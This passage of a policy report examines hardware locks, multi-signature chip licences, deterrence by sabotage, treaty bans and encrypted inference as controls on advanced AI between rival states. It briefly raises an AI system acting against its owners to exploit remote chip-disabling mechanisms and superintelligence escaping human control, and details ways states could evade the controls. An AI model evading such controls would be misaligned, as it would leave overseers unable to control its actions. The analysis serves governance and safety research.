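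Belfield does not suggest sharing keys with an adversary, and calls a joint AI project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable" because the technology has too much military value and the risk of espionage is too high. These objections apply most strongly to building a model together. Two rivals that kept separate projects and shared only a cryptographic lock would expose fewer secrets to each other, though each would still have to let the other check its chips.

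The lock can also be applied at the end of training, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls model locking. A secure processor controls everything that enters or leaves the AI chip and encrypts any part of the weights that leaves. The developer can train and test the model but cannot release it or move it to ordinary chips without a decryption key. A regulator or treaty organisation could hold that key, or several parties could hold it jointly.

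Model locking does not stop developers from misusing a model on their own premises, as Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge. This gap is serious for a rival state because a government could use a locked model for weapons research or cyberattacks without ever releasing it. Rivals would need to combine model locking with some control over how the developer runs the model.

The simplest veto that Aarne and Petrie consider would cover nearly all serious AI work. Each bloc of states could disable much of the other blocs' compute by refusing to renew the operating licences for their chips. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use this power regularly. Its value lies in bargaining, because a bloc that was behind in AI could use the threat of a shutdown to demand that the leader slow down or share its technology.

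Aarne and Petrie compare this with a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, under which states would threaten to sabotage rival AI projects to deter one another from racing ahead. Refusing a licence would have a similar effect with less risk of escalation. A narrower version would require signatures only for training runs that advance the frontier or for much larger deployments of existing models. It would not affect most users, but it is harder to build because the chip has to detect which jobs need signatures.

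In *d/acc* (2025), an essay on steering technology towards defence, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a licence that would stop everyone's chips at once to buy time in an emergency. According to Windows Central, industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that needed three signatures every week from major international bodies, including one non-military body, to keep running. The aim was to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

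As long as the signatories published them, Buterin's signatures would work on any device in any country, so nobody could stop a rival's computers while keeping their own running. This makes the licence harder to abuse than one that each bloc issues separately, but also a weaker bargaining tool, because a state that withheld its signature would lose its own AI too.

| What needs signatures | Intended keyholders | If a keyholder does not sign |
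|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run (*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) | Regulators, auditors or an international body | The run does not start |
| Starting a large training run (Belfield) | Parties to an allied chip agreement | The run does not start |
| Releasing a model's weights (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | An oversight body or several parties | The developer can still use the model internally |
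| Running another bloc's chips (Aarne and Petrie) | Rival blocs | That bloc's chips stop |
| Running any industrial AI chip (*d/acc*) | International bodies | Chips stop everywhere |
| Changing the rules on all chips (Aarne and Petrie) | Major states or blocs | The old rules stay until they expire |

### How states would sign new rules

Aarne and Petrie work out the last row of the table in the most detail. Under this design, states do not approve individual computations. They approve a set of rules, written as software for the guarantee processors, and each processor then applies the rules by itself. One rule might be to refuse any training run above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks. The signing works as follows:

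1. When a manufacturer assembles a chip, it stores every approver's public key in the guarantee processor. The approvers are a small group of major states or blocs, and each keeps its own private key.
2. The processor accepts new rules only if all the approvers have signed them.
3. Every set of rules has an expiry date, perhaps three months away. A clock on the device keeps track, and the chip locks itself if its owner has not installed newer rules by then.
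4. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can sign an extension of the current ones.

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and the European Union. In January, all three sign rules that expire at the end of March. In March, the United States proposes a stricter limit on training runs, and China refuses to sign it. The United States and the European Union then sign an extension that keeps the January rules in force until the end of June. China has blocked the new limit, but it cannot switch off anyone's chips by refusing to extend the old rules.

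Requiring unanimity makes it hard for one group of states to use the rules for its own political ends. It also lets the approver least worried about a risk decide whether the rules address it. Adding approvers slows negotiations and makes it more likely that one of them has a high tolerance for risk. But if only the major powers are approvers, smaller states may see little reason to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie suggest that those states could act together as one approver.

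The expiry dates prevent a government from gaining an advantage by updating late. Without them, a government could agree to a stricter rule, wait for the others to install it, and keep the old rules on its own chips, leaving it the only one free to do what the new rule forbids. It could also install the new rules for an inspection and return to the old ones afterwards. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an existing defence against this second trick, in which a device stores a minimum version number and rejects older software. This defence doesn't work on a chip that never received the update, but an expiry date eventually stops both tricks.

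Three months is only an example. Aarne and Petrie suggest about one month for the first versions, so that engineers can fix bugs quickly, and longer periods once the software is stable. The periods might have to shrink again if AI advanced so fast that the rules needed frequent changes. Different kinds of update could also need different signatures. A bug fix might need fewer than a new restriction, though the approvers would have to make sure nobody had hidden a restriction in the fix.

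### Votes instead of vetoes

The main alternative to unanimity is k-of-n voting in which some states have more votes than others. A large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote too. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist any version in which the others could outvote them, because there is no clear way to guarantee that future rules will be neutral. A majority could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly in one country. It might do so out of political hostility, or to force a leading developer to share its technology.

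Each major state would therefore try to get the n − k + 1 votes needed to block a rule, which is three votes if a rule needs 10 out of 12 to pass. Suppose three major states have three votes each and three smaller states have one each. Each major state then has a veto, but together they have only nine votes, so they need the support of at least one smaller state to pass a rule.

A small change in the numbers can take that influence away. If passing a rule takes 8 of 10 votes and three major states have three votes each, each of them still has a veto. But the three can now pass any rule without help. A rule therefore passes whenever all three agree and fails otherwise, so the remaining state's single vote never affects the result.

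A major state might still accept the risk of being outvoted if it did not know who would lead in AI. It could value a majority's power to restrain the leader more than it feared being restrained as the leader itself. Aarne and Petrie mention this possibility but base their main design on vetoes. The uncertainty would probably fade as one state pulled ahead, so this agreement would be easiest to reach early.

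### Deadlock and double signing

Requiring unanimous signatures is dangerous when the rules also expire. If the approving states fail to agree before the current rules expire, all the chips lock, so one state could refuse to sign until the others made concessions. The threat would be most serious if that state had found a way to disable the lock on its own chips, because they would keep running while everyone else's shut down. Extensions remove this threat by keeping the current rules in force without the holdout's signature.

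Extensions allow another kind of cheating. Suppose all the approvers learn of a new danger and sign stricter rules, but one of them also secretly signs an extension of the old rules and installs it in a few of its own data centres. The chips there have no way to detect the newer rules, so they keep following the old ones. If an extension needs only one signature, a state can do this alone.

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes double signing harder but brings back the threat of a shutdown. If an extension needs e signatures from n approvers, e of them can double-sign in secret and n − e + 1 of them can force a shutdown. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so making either abuse harder makes the other easier.

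| Approvers (n) | Signatures for an extension (e) | States needed to double-sign | States needed to force a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With five approvers and a majority rule, three states must collude to commit either abuse. With three approvers, any two can threaten a shutdown to extract concessions from the third. With only two, a single state can always commit one of the abuses. Two rivals who want to bind each other must therefore add other approvers or find a remedy that does not depend on counting signatures.

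Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical remedies. One is for chips to prove remotely which rules they are running. This would reveal a data centre still using the old ones. A government could evade this check by moving some chips to a secret site and claiming they had been lost in transit.

The other remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside its own guarantee processor, which would put a serial number or date on everything it signed and keep a record. If it had already signed new rules starting on 1 April, it would not sign an extension of the old ones past that date. This could prevent double signing altogether, but only if the approver had no copy of the key elsewhere, and the other states would want proof of that. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

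Neither remedy helps if a state finds a flaw that frees its chips from the rules and then vetoes the repair, leaving everyone else bound. Aarne and Petrie concede that this possibility alone could make the arrangement unacceptable to many important states, and they think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable.

### Fallback rules

An expired licence or set of rules would do less damage if the chips could still perform some tasks. Aarne and Petrie propose permanent fallback rules, a "baseline ruleset" that they compare to a bill of rights. These rules might allow any computation on a small group of chips with slow connections between them, limited to roughly the computing power that criminals could get from consumer hardware anyway. They might also allow certain approved tasks, such as running a model that the authorities had found to be safe.

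A hospital could then keep using an approved model while governments argued about new rules. Extensions might become unnecessary, which would also remove the opportunity for double signing. States might be more willing to accept majority voting, because a state that disliked a new rule could refuse it and use the fallback instead. But that state could not do advanced AI research until the dispute ended, which major powers would probably find intolerable. Fallback rules would also be very hard to build into the first versions of the chips.

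Another option is to accept that a dispute can stop AI research. If advanced AI could endanger everyone, it might be reasonable to develop it only with the consent of all major powers. Aarne and Petrie think this would be most feasible if engineers could separate research chips from the chips that run existing services. A deadlock would then halt new development but leave critical systems working.

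States that fear abusive rules in the future might prefer a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. This needs no special technology if the rules never expire, because owners can install the updates that give them more freedom and ignore the rest. But they can also ignore security fixes, and nobody can add a restriction when a new danger appears. Aarne and Petrie imagine using a ratchet after a major AI accident. New chips would at first run only tasks known to be safe, and the approvers would gradually allow more.

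### The power to refuse

A veto prevents one reckless party from taking a risk on everyone's behalf, but it also gives each holder great power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that in other fields, giving many stakeholders a veto has blocked useful projects, including some that would have served the goals the vetoes were meant to protect. The paper also warns that hackers, or an AI system acting against its owners' wishes, might exploit a mechanism that can disable chips remotely.

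This paper, like Aarne and Petrie, would limit the controls to specialised AI chips and leave personal devices alone. Aarne and Petrie would also restrict the agreement to genuine threats to international security, and they suggest that members write protections against abuse into their national laws or constitutions.

Some safeguards, such as extensions, weaken the protection that the lock was supposed to give the weaker state. Extensions keep businesses running during a dispute, but they also let the leading state continue its research under the old rules while the weaker state objects. The weaker state is safe if the old rules already limit the leader. Otherwise, its veto over new rules does little to help, because it wants a new restriction and the leader can refuse to sign it. The weaker state would have to secure the important limits in the first set of rules, or insist on a licence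 that it could withhold.

### How close the proposals are to working

As of April 2026, joint control of training runs had no prototype, and Ansari put it in the lowest class of readiness, for concepts without a clear route to implementation. Open questions include how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay the signatures would add. Aarne and Petrie's extensions partly deal with signatories who do not reply, but only for rule changes. A start switch has no equivalent, so silence has the same effect as a refusal.

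Some of the components are closer to use. Intel already sells processors with extra features that customers can activate through software. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that a basic licence for AI chips could be ready within a year, because manufacturers could add it to existing chips with a software update, though a well-resourced government might be able to bypass that version. They estimate that the research needed for model locking would take one to five years. In each case, requiring several signatures instead of one is a modest addition. Building a chip that rival states all trust to check those signatures is much harder, especially when one of them has the chip in its own territory.

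The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* predicted in August 2024 that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027. Its estimates suggest that the most secure version, which builds the protections into the AI chip itself, would take longer. Adding these protections to all the leading designs might take one to four years, and the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the process would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034. Attaching security hardware to existing chips would be faster but would probably be easier to defeat.

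The delay matters because these controls are feasible only while a few companies make nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips. Ansari warns that this period is running out, and that research and deployment could take about as long as it lasts. A lagging state also has limited time to negotiate, because its threat to resist is strongest before the leader pulls far ahead. That may be years before anyone can build the controls the lagging state wants.

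## The case against shared keys between rivals

Aarne and Petrie designed the signing system for rival states in more detail than anyone else, yet they suspect that a simpler agreement would last longer. States would still fit guarantee processors to their AI chips, but the processors would only report what the chips had done. A state could break the rules at any time, but the others would find out and retaliate.

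### Verification and retaliation

Under this kind of agreement, each state uses its processors to prove that its data centres respect agreed limits. If a state breaks the limits or stops supplying proof, it can expect the others to punish it, most simply by no longer following the limits.

One argument against shared keys is that they slow a state's response when its rival cheats. Suppose two states agree not to train models above a certain size, and one spends two years secretly working out how to evade the limit before the other finds out. If the agreement rests on verification, the second state can begin its own large training run within a week, and the first keeps only the head start it already had. If locked chips enforce the limit, the second state's engineers must first break into their own chips, which could take months while the first state continues training. In the simple model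 Aarne and Petrie use to compare the two agreements, the one that gives the first defector less of an advantage is more stable.

Rules are also hard to write in advance. A chip that enforced them on its own would need a program to decide, from technical data, whether any possible computation was dangerous. But the danger often depends on how someone later uses the results, which the chip cannot observe. People reading verified reports, by contrast, can ask questions and demand safety tests. Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which chips refuse a few plainly dangerous kinds of training and states share verified test results for other powerful models.

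Aarne and Petrie also give the strongest arguments for shared keys. A state that retaliates by leaving the agreement helps to destroy it, and everyone may then rush to use the methods they had forbidden. Binding rules slow that collapse. They also preserve the influence of a state that has fallen behind, whose threat to start racing again would mean little to a leader with a long head start. Finally, retaliation comes too late if a state that cheats can gain a decisive advantage within hours. Aarne and Petrie did not find this plausible in April 2025, but faster AI progress would undermine that judgement before any other part of their argument.

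Even an agreement based on verification might need a lock for chips that a government reports as lost. If every chip needed a licence to operate, the government could show that it was refusing licences to the missing ones.

### Chips that someone else can switch off

A more basic objection to operating licences is that few governments want their computers to depend on a foreign power's signature. The dispute became public in the summer of 2025. American lawmakers had proposed that exported AI chips be able to verify their own location, and at the end of July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over alleged security risks in a chip the company sold in China.

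A few days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He denied that Nvidia's chips had any such features and argued that they never should, because a built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states will try to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws. He accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, since the owner chooses to use them. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, but that does not make the security argument wrong.

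Proponents of shared keys can answer part of this objection. The licence would be public, and a thief who stole one keyholder's share could not sign anything alone. But an attacker could stop the chips without forging a signature, by knocking the signing computers offline until the current licences expire. This has the same effect as a keyholder refusing to sign, and under a 2-of-2 rule the attacker needs to do it to only one keyholder.

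A state would also worry about security hardware designed by a rival. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the guarantee processors for another's chips, it could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict those chips. They propose putting two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device whenever the two disagree. This might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the cost of the AI chip. With two processors, neither bloc could secretly loosen the rules, but either could still shut down the devices by making its own processor disagree on purpose.

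Narrower controls are harder to abuse. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a region lock, which stops a chip from working unless it can confirm that it is close enough to an approved server. The server's owner can decide where chips work but cannot single out one user's chips. That might suit a government trying to stop smuggling, but it gives a weaker state no say over how a rival uses chips on the rival's own territory.

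### Deterrence by sabotage

A state can also restrain a rival without any shared device, by threatening to sabotage its AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that a rival racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task, will either lose control of it and endanger everyone or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Other states therefore have reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a rival that expects sabotage has less reason to begin.

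Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and gain access to their phones and offices.
2. Saboteurs secretly steal weights, spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or their power plants and delete code.
4. Armed forces strike the data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to more data centres or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

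Hendrycks and colleagues expect milder forms of sabotage to be enough. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim may not recognise the sabotage. Data centres are also hard to protect. No one can reliably defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still reach it there. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that this kind of deterrence already exists by default and needs no treaty.

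To keep deterrence by sabotage stable, each side must know that the other is able and willing to carry it out, and both must understand the escalation ladder well enough not to mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. They should agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, and should build them far from cities. They also need inspections that can distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary consumer service, and must keep large stocks of chips away from terrorists and reckless governments.

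Critics doubt that these conditions can be met. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a believable threat, and that the proposal in its current form does not meet the necessary conditions. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares the proposal with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is an unmistakable trigger. A training run has no such trigger, and may look like many earlier ones until it produces something dangerous.

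*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to compare the two situations. In its nuclear version, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, I is the cost of attacking, and D is the damage from retaliation. Let I be 10 and D be 1,000. If the strike has an even chance of disarming the enemy, the prize must exceed 1,020. If the chance is one in ten, it must exceed 9,100. A secure ability to retaliate therefore keeps the peace. In the AI race the loser has no such ability, because in the model the winner dominates it in every field.

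This argument is weaker against MAIM than it appears, since Hendrycks and colleagues want states to strike before anyone has won. But it shows that a state loses its deterrent if it recognises the danger too late. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway before letting a rival's lead become insurmountable. On that view, the useful question is how to make the threats less dangerous.

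*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. It also warns that deterrence could lead to escalation if someone in the chain of command misses a message, although an unrestrained race carries that risk too. However, deterrence could allow time for research on making AI safe.

A shared lock could supply some of what the critics find missing. The states would write the red line into the chips' rules and could enforce it by refusing a licence before resorting to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues list "joint off-switches" among the measures that would make MAIM more stable. But a lock works only on chips whose owner has agreed to install it, so states would probably keep sabotage, which needs no such agreement, in reserve for a rival that refused the lock or found a way round it.

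### A ban on building the system

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, would ban all member states from developing or deploying such a system. Joint custody would not address their concern, because they expect the system to escape human control no matter who holds the keys.

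Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) defend a halt more fully in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They reject the alternative of a joint international project because an international body would know no better than a company how to make a superintelligence share human values. They regard even a 10 per cent chance of extinction as unacceptable. They want the halt to begin before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because once one exists, governments would have to control every use of it as well as further training.

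The treaty draft still allows a good deal of computing. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs, and clusters of chips against Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's agency authorises an exception |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |
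| Training from 10²² FLOP up to those limits | Reported in advance; the agency can monitor, refuse or pause it |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free of oversight |
| Clusters stronger than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Smaller clusters | Allowed elsewhere, but not for banned training |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would take roughly two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models in the monitored facilities, as long as inspectors could distinguish this from forbidden training. The treaty's council could also approve exceptions by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

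Limits on computing would not be enough if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took 27 times as much computation. The halt therefore extends to research on better training methods, though they admit that restricting such research is normally bad.

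The draft addresses the commitment problem by allowing force and setting unusual terms for withdrawal. Members may sabotage or destroy facilities that threaten to produce superintelligence, after trying milder measures if there is time. A state that wants to withdraw must give a year's notice and, under supervision, give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would therefore lose the means to win the race, although the other members might have to enforce that requirement against a powerful country.

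Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the abilities it would forbid, and because states will break a treaty that lacks verification and the threat of force. The draft includes both, so the remaining objection is that major powers might not sign. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds that the book argues much more fully for the danger than for a treaty as the best remedy or for enacting it now.

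Supporters of shared keys can point out that a ban also needs enforcement. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a joint lock on its weights is a poor safeguard, but a joint lock on starting the training run could prevent it from being built. Chips could be set to block any run above 10²⁴ FLOP until every major power signed a change to the rules, so no single government could lift the halt alone. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips but would rely on inspectors at first.

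Rivals could use data-centre controls without waiting for hardware-enabled controls built into chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) finds no technological obstacle to data-centre controls, including kill switches. It gives the chip controls its lowest rating, which is for technology without working prototypes.

### Two people with the same employer

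AI companies already use a modest form of shared control, but only among their own staff. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. According to the company's accompanying report, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Access expires after a limited time.

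The main benefit is that a hacker who takes over one employee's account is less likely to reach the weights. Anthropic did not claim to be secure against "sophisticated insiders", which includes anyone who can request temporary access to the systems that process the weights. Two such employees acting together could approve each other's requests.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March, proposes stricter rules. SL5 is the highest security level in a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, and means protection that could plausibly withstand attacks by the most capable governments. Two authorised people would have to approve sensitive operations on the weights or the keys protecting them, and at least one would need the highest level of clearance. The company could enforce joint approval by splitting a cryptographic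 key between the two people. Two cleared people would also have to be present at all times in the areas that house the systems. The standard quotes US government guidance that recommends rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

RAND's more recent advice puts less weight on requiring a second person's approval. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers organisations safeguards for each stage of an AI system's life. RAND's table of controls for model weights includes encryption, restrictions based on an employee's role, and guarded storage areas, but no such requirement.

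Shared control is much easier to run when the keyholders have the same employer. If one falls ill, comes under suspicion or refuses a routine request, a manager can appoint someone else the same day. Two rival states have no manager above them, so a lost key share or a refusal can go unresolved indefinitely. This is a good reason to keep shared keys inside one organisation if the aim is to stop theft.

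Splitting keys between employees of the same organisation does nothing to reassure a rival, because their employer can replace them all. The two officers in a missile launch centre, similarly, both answered to the same President. Proponents of keys shared between states want to restrain the organisation itself, which requires at least one keyholder whom it cannot dismiss.

Even a company's internal lock may depend on outsiders, because cloud providers own many of the machines that store and run its models. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage by teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but probably could not. Anthropic's 2025 report says that such partners must have equivalent security controls, including approval procedures for access. Anthropic can require this by contract, but it has no direct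 control over its partners' engineers.

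## Whether a model can be used without anyone holding it whole

A key shared by two states protects a model's weights only until the states first use the model, because whoever controls the computer that runs it gets a full, readable copy. The protection can last beyond the first use only if the model can run without the complete weights ever appearing in one place.

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) and homomorphic encryption allow a model to be used without anyone holding it whole. They calculate on weights that stay secret-shared or encrypted, but both are very slow. Model splitting gives each party a different part of the weights and runs at close to normal speed, but a party may be able to rebuild the part it lacks. The keyholders could instead decrypt the weights inside a trusted execution environment, though the weights are then only as safe as the hardware. *SecureInfer* (2025)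 combined such an environment with an AI chip and ran a language model almost as fast as the chip alone.

### Multiplying numbers that stay secret

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by the weights and adds the results. Multiplication is the hard part for keyholders who have only shares, because the product depends on how one keyholder's share of the weight combines with the other's share of the input. Donald Beaver published the usual solution in 1991. The keyholders prepare three secret numbers in advance, where the third is the product of the first two, and use them to mask the weight and the input.

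Suppose keyholders A and B want to multiply a weight of 6 by an input of 4, with all arithmetic modulo 17. The prepared triple is 5, 7 and 1, because 5 × 7 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 1. For every number, A and B each hold a share, and the two shares add up to the number:

| | Real value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Input | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| First mask | 5 | 2 | 3 |
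| Second mask | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| Product of the masks | 1 | 3 | 15 |

They then proceed as follows:

1. A and B each subtract their share of the first mask from their share of the weight and publish the result. A publishes 7 and B publishes 11. These add up to 1, which is the weight minus the mask.
2. They do the same with the input and the second mask. A publishes 4 and B publishes 10, which add up to 14.
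3. Each multiplies their share of the second mask by 1 and their share of the first mask by 14, and adds both results to their share of the masks' product. A also adds 1 × 14. A ends up with 5 and B with 2.
4. These are shares of the answer, 7. This is correct, because 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 7.

The method works because the weight is 5 + 1 and the input is 7 + 14, so their product is (5 × 7) + (1 × 7) + (14 × 5) + (1 × 14). A and B hold shares of 5 × 7, of 7 and of 5, and the numbers 1 and 14 are public.

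The published 1 reveals nothing about the weight because every possible weight would produce a 1 under exactly one mask, and neither keyholder knows the mask. A single key share reveals nothing about a secret for the same reason. Each mask is safe to use only once. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* that using a mask twice reveals the difference between the two values it hides.

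In a real model, A and B would keep the 5 and the 2 to themselves, use them as shares of the input to the next step, and reveal only the model's final answer. The triples can be prepared long before anyone asks a question, but A and B have to be careful about who prepares them, because a dealer who told A the masks would let A recover every weight.

### Why the non-linear steps cost more

Multiplying by one set of weights and then by another has the same effect as multiplying once by a combined set, so stacking layers would achieve nothing without non-linear steps between them. In some models, this step sets every negative number to zero. Language models also turn scores into probabilities, which takes exponentials and a division.

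Shares are badly suited to finding a number's sign. Suppose the remainders 0 to 8 stand for themselves, 9 to 16 stand for −8 to −1, and A's share is 5. If B's share is 2, the number is 7, but if B's share is 5, the number is 10, which stands for −7. A cannot tell these cases apart, so the two need a longer protocol to work out the sign without revealing the number.

The fastest recent systems prepare for these steps too. A and B publish the number plus a random mask, then apply one-time keys made for that mask, which give each of them a share of the non-linear result. This saves messages, but according to Xue and colleagues, a single query to LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, uses 256 gigabytes of prepared material, more than 90 per cent of it such keys. Making the keys without a dealer takes far more work than answering the query. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) find in *FuseFSS* that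 even with the keys ready, the non-linear steps and the rounding of results are now the main bottleneck, because AI chips handle the multiplications quickly.

Homomorphic encryption has a similar weakness. Most of these systems use a type that can only add and multiply, so engineers approximate exponentials and divisions with long chains of multiplications. Encrypted data can go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before the computer has to refresh it, an operation called bootstrapping. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) measured 0.37 seconds for one refresh on an Nvidia H100, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, needed 1,072 refreshes to produce one token (a word or part of a word).

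### Parties who cheat or stop early

Most fast MPC systems are secure only if the parties follow the protocol, though the parties may study everything they see. Rivals cannot assume that the other side will follow it. Suppose B publishes 12 instead of 11 in the first step above. The two published numbers now add up to 2, and the rest of the calculation gives 11, which is the right answer for a weight of 7. B has in effect changed a weight of the jointly held model, and A cannot detect this.

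Stronger protocols attach a secret check value to each share, so that an altered share almost always fails the check. Xue and colleagues estimate the added data and time for BERT-Base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights that processes text but does not generate it. The prepared material for one query grows from 17.1 to 37.6 gigabytes, and the time over a fast local network rises from 18.8 to 43.9 seconds, most of it spent delivering that material. For LLaMA2-7B, the prepared material grows from 256 to 563 gigabytes. Two states with machines in different countries would have a slower connection than the local network in these estimates.

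Xue and colleagues propose to avoid the deliveries by having a small protected module beside each party's AI chip generate the material. In their performance model, this makes the cheat-resistant version of BERT-Base about 11 times faster. But both parties would have to trust the modules, and the security proof doesn't cover physical attacks on them.

Check values do not stop a party from quitting before the exchange is complete. When A and B exchange their shares of the answer, one share arrives first. If B receives A's share, 5, and then withholds its own, 2, B knows that the answer is 7 and A learns nothing about it.

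The computer scientist Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol can rule this out in general when half or more of the parties may cheat. He considered two parties who toss a coin by exchanging messages. If they exchange r rounds, one of them can always bias the coin by stopping early, and this bias shrinks no faster than 1/r. More rounds can reduce the bias but never remove it. A protocol that could carry out every computation fairly could also toss a fair coin, so no such protocol exists for two parties.

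With a language model, the keyholders can easily limit the damage by revealing the answer one token at a time. A party that walks away then gains at most one token, and the other can refuse to go on. The risk is greater if they reveal a long answer all at once, or if the information they want is a single word.

Adding a third party can avoid the problem Cleve identified. If at most one of the three cheats, the other two can finish the calculation and all the honest parties get the answer. But under this 2-of-3 rule, any two parties can overrule the third. Two rivals who each insist on a veto therefore have to accept that either could get the answer and quit before the other has it.

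### Speeds in 2026

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, identifies PUMA as the first MPC system to run a model with 7 billion weights. PUMA took about five minutes per token, with three parties who all followed the protocol. BumbleBee, a two-party system, has also run a model of that size. Most other tests have used models no larger than about the size of BERT.

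Smaller models run much faster. In tests by Ma and colleagues, two rule-following parties ran BERT-large, which has about 340 million weights, on a 128-token text in 3.0 seconds. They exchanged 2.4 gigabytes in that time and had already used 37 gigabytes of prepared keys. The system is meant to hide the text, so it treats the model's weights as public by default. Keeping the weights secret too would add work, because a party can multiply its share by a public weight without help but needs a triple and an exchange of messages to multiply by a secret one.

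More keyholders also mean more delay. *Federated Inference* (2026) tested much smaller models and found that going from two parties to five raised the response time from under a second to several seconds. Slow connections caused only part of the delay, since even on a single machine, with no network involved, the largest of these models took 0.4 milliseconds to run normally and about 75 milliseconds under the protocol.

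Homomorphic encryption avoids the constant messages because one server does all the computation. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.2 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on one Nvidia A100. This figure is the sum of timings for the model's parts. *Cachemir* (2026) had earlier reported 1.6 minutes per token for the same model, but its method took 8.2 minutes when Yu and colleagues rebuilt it in their own software. Speeds from different laboratories are therefore only roughly comparable.

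Reading a question is faster than writing an answer because the model can process all the question's tokens together. In September, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced Themis, an open-source system that took 366 seconds to run Llama-3-8B on 128 encrypted tokens with one H100, compared with 1,652 seconds for an older method on the same hardware. Two months later, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported times of 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight in *TurboFHE*.

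| Work | Method | Model | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, according to *From Models to Services* | MPC, three parties | 7 billion weights | About 5 minutes per token |
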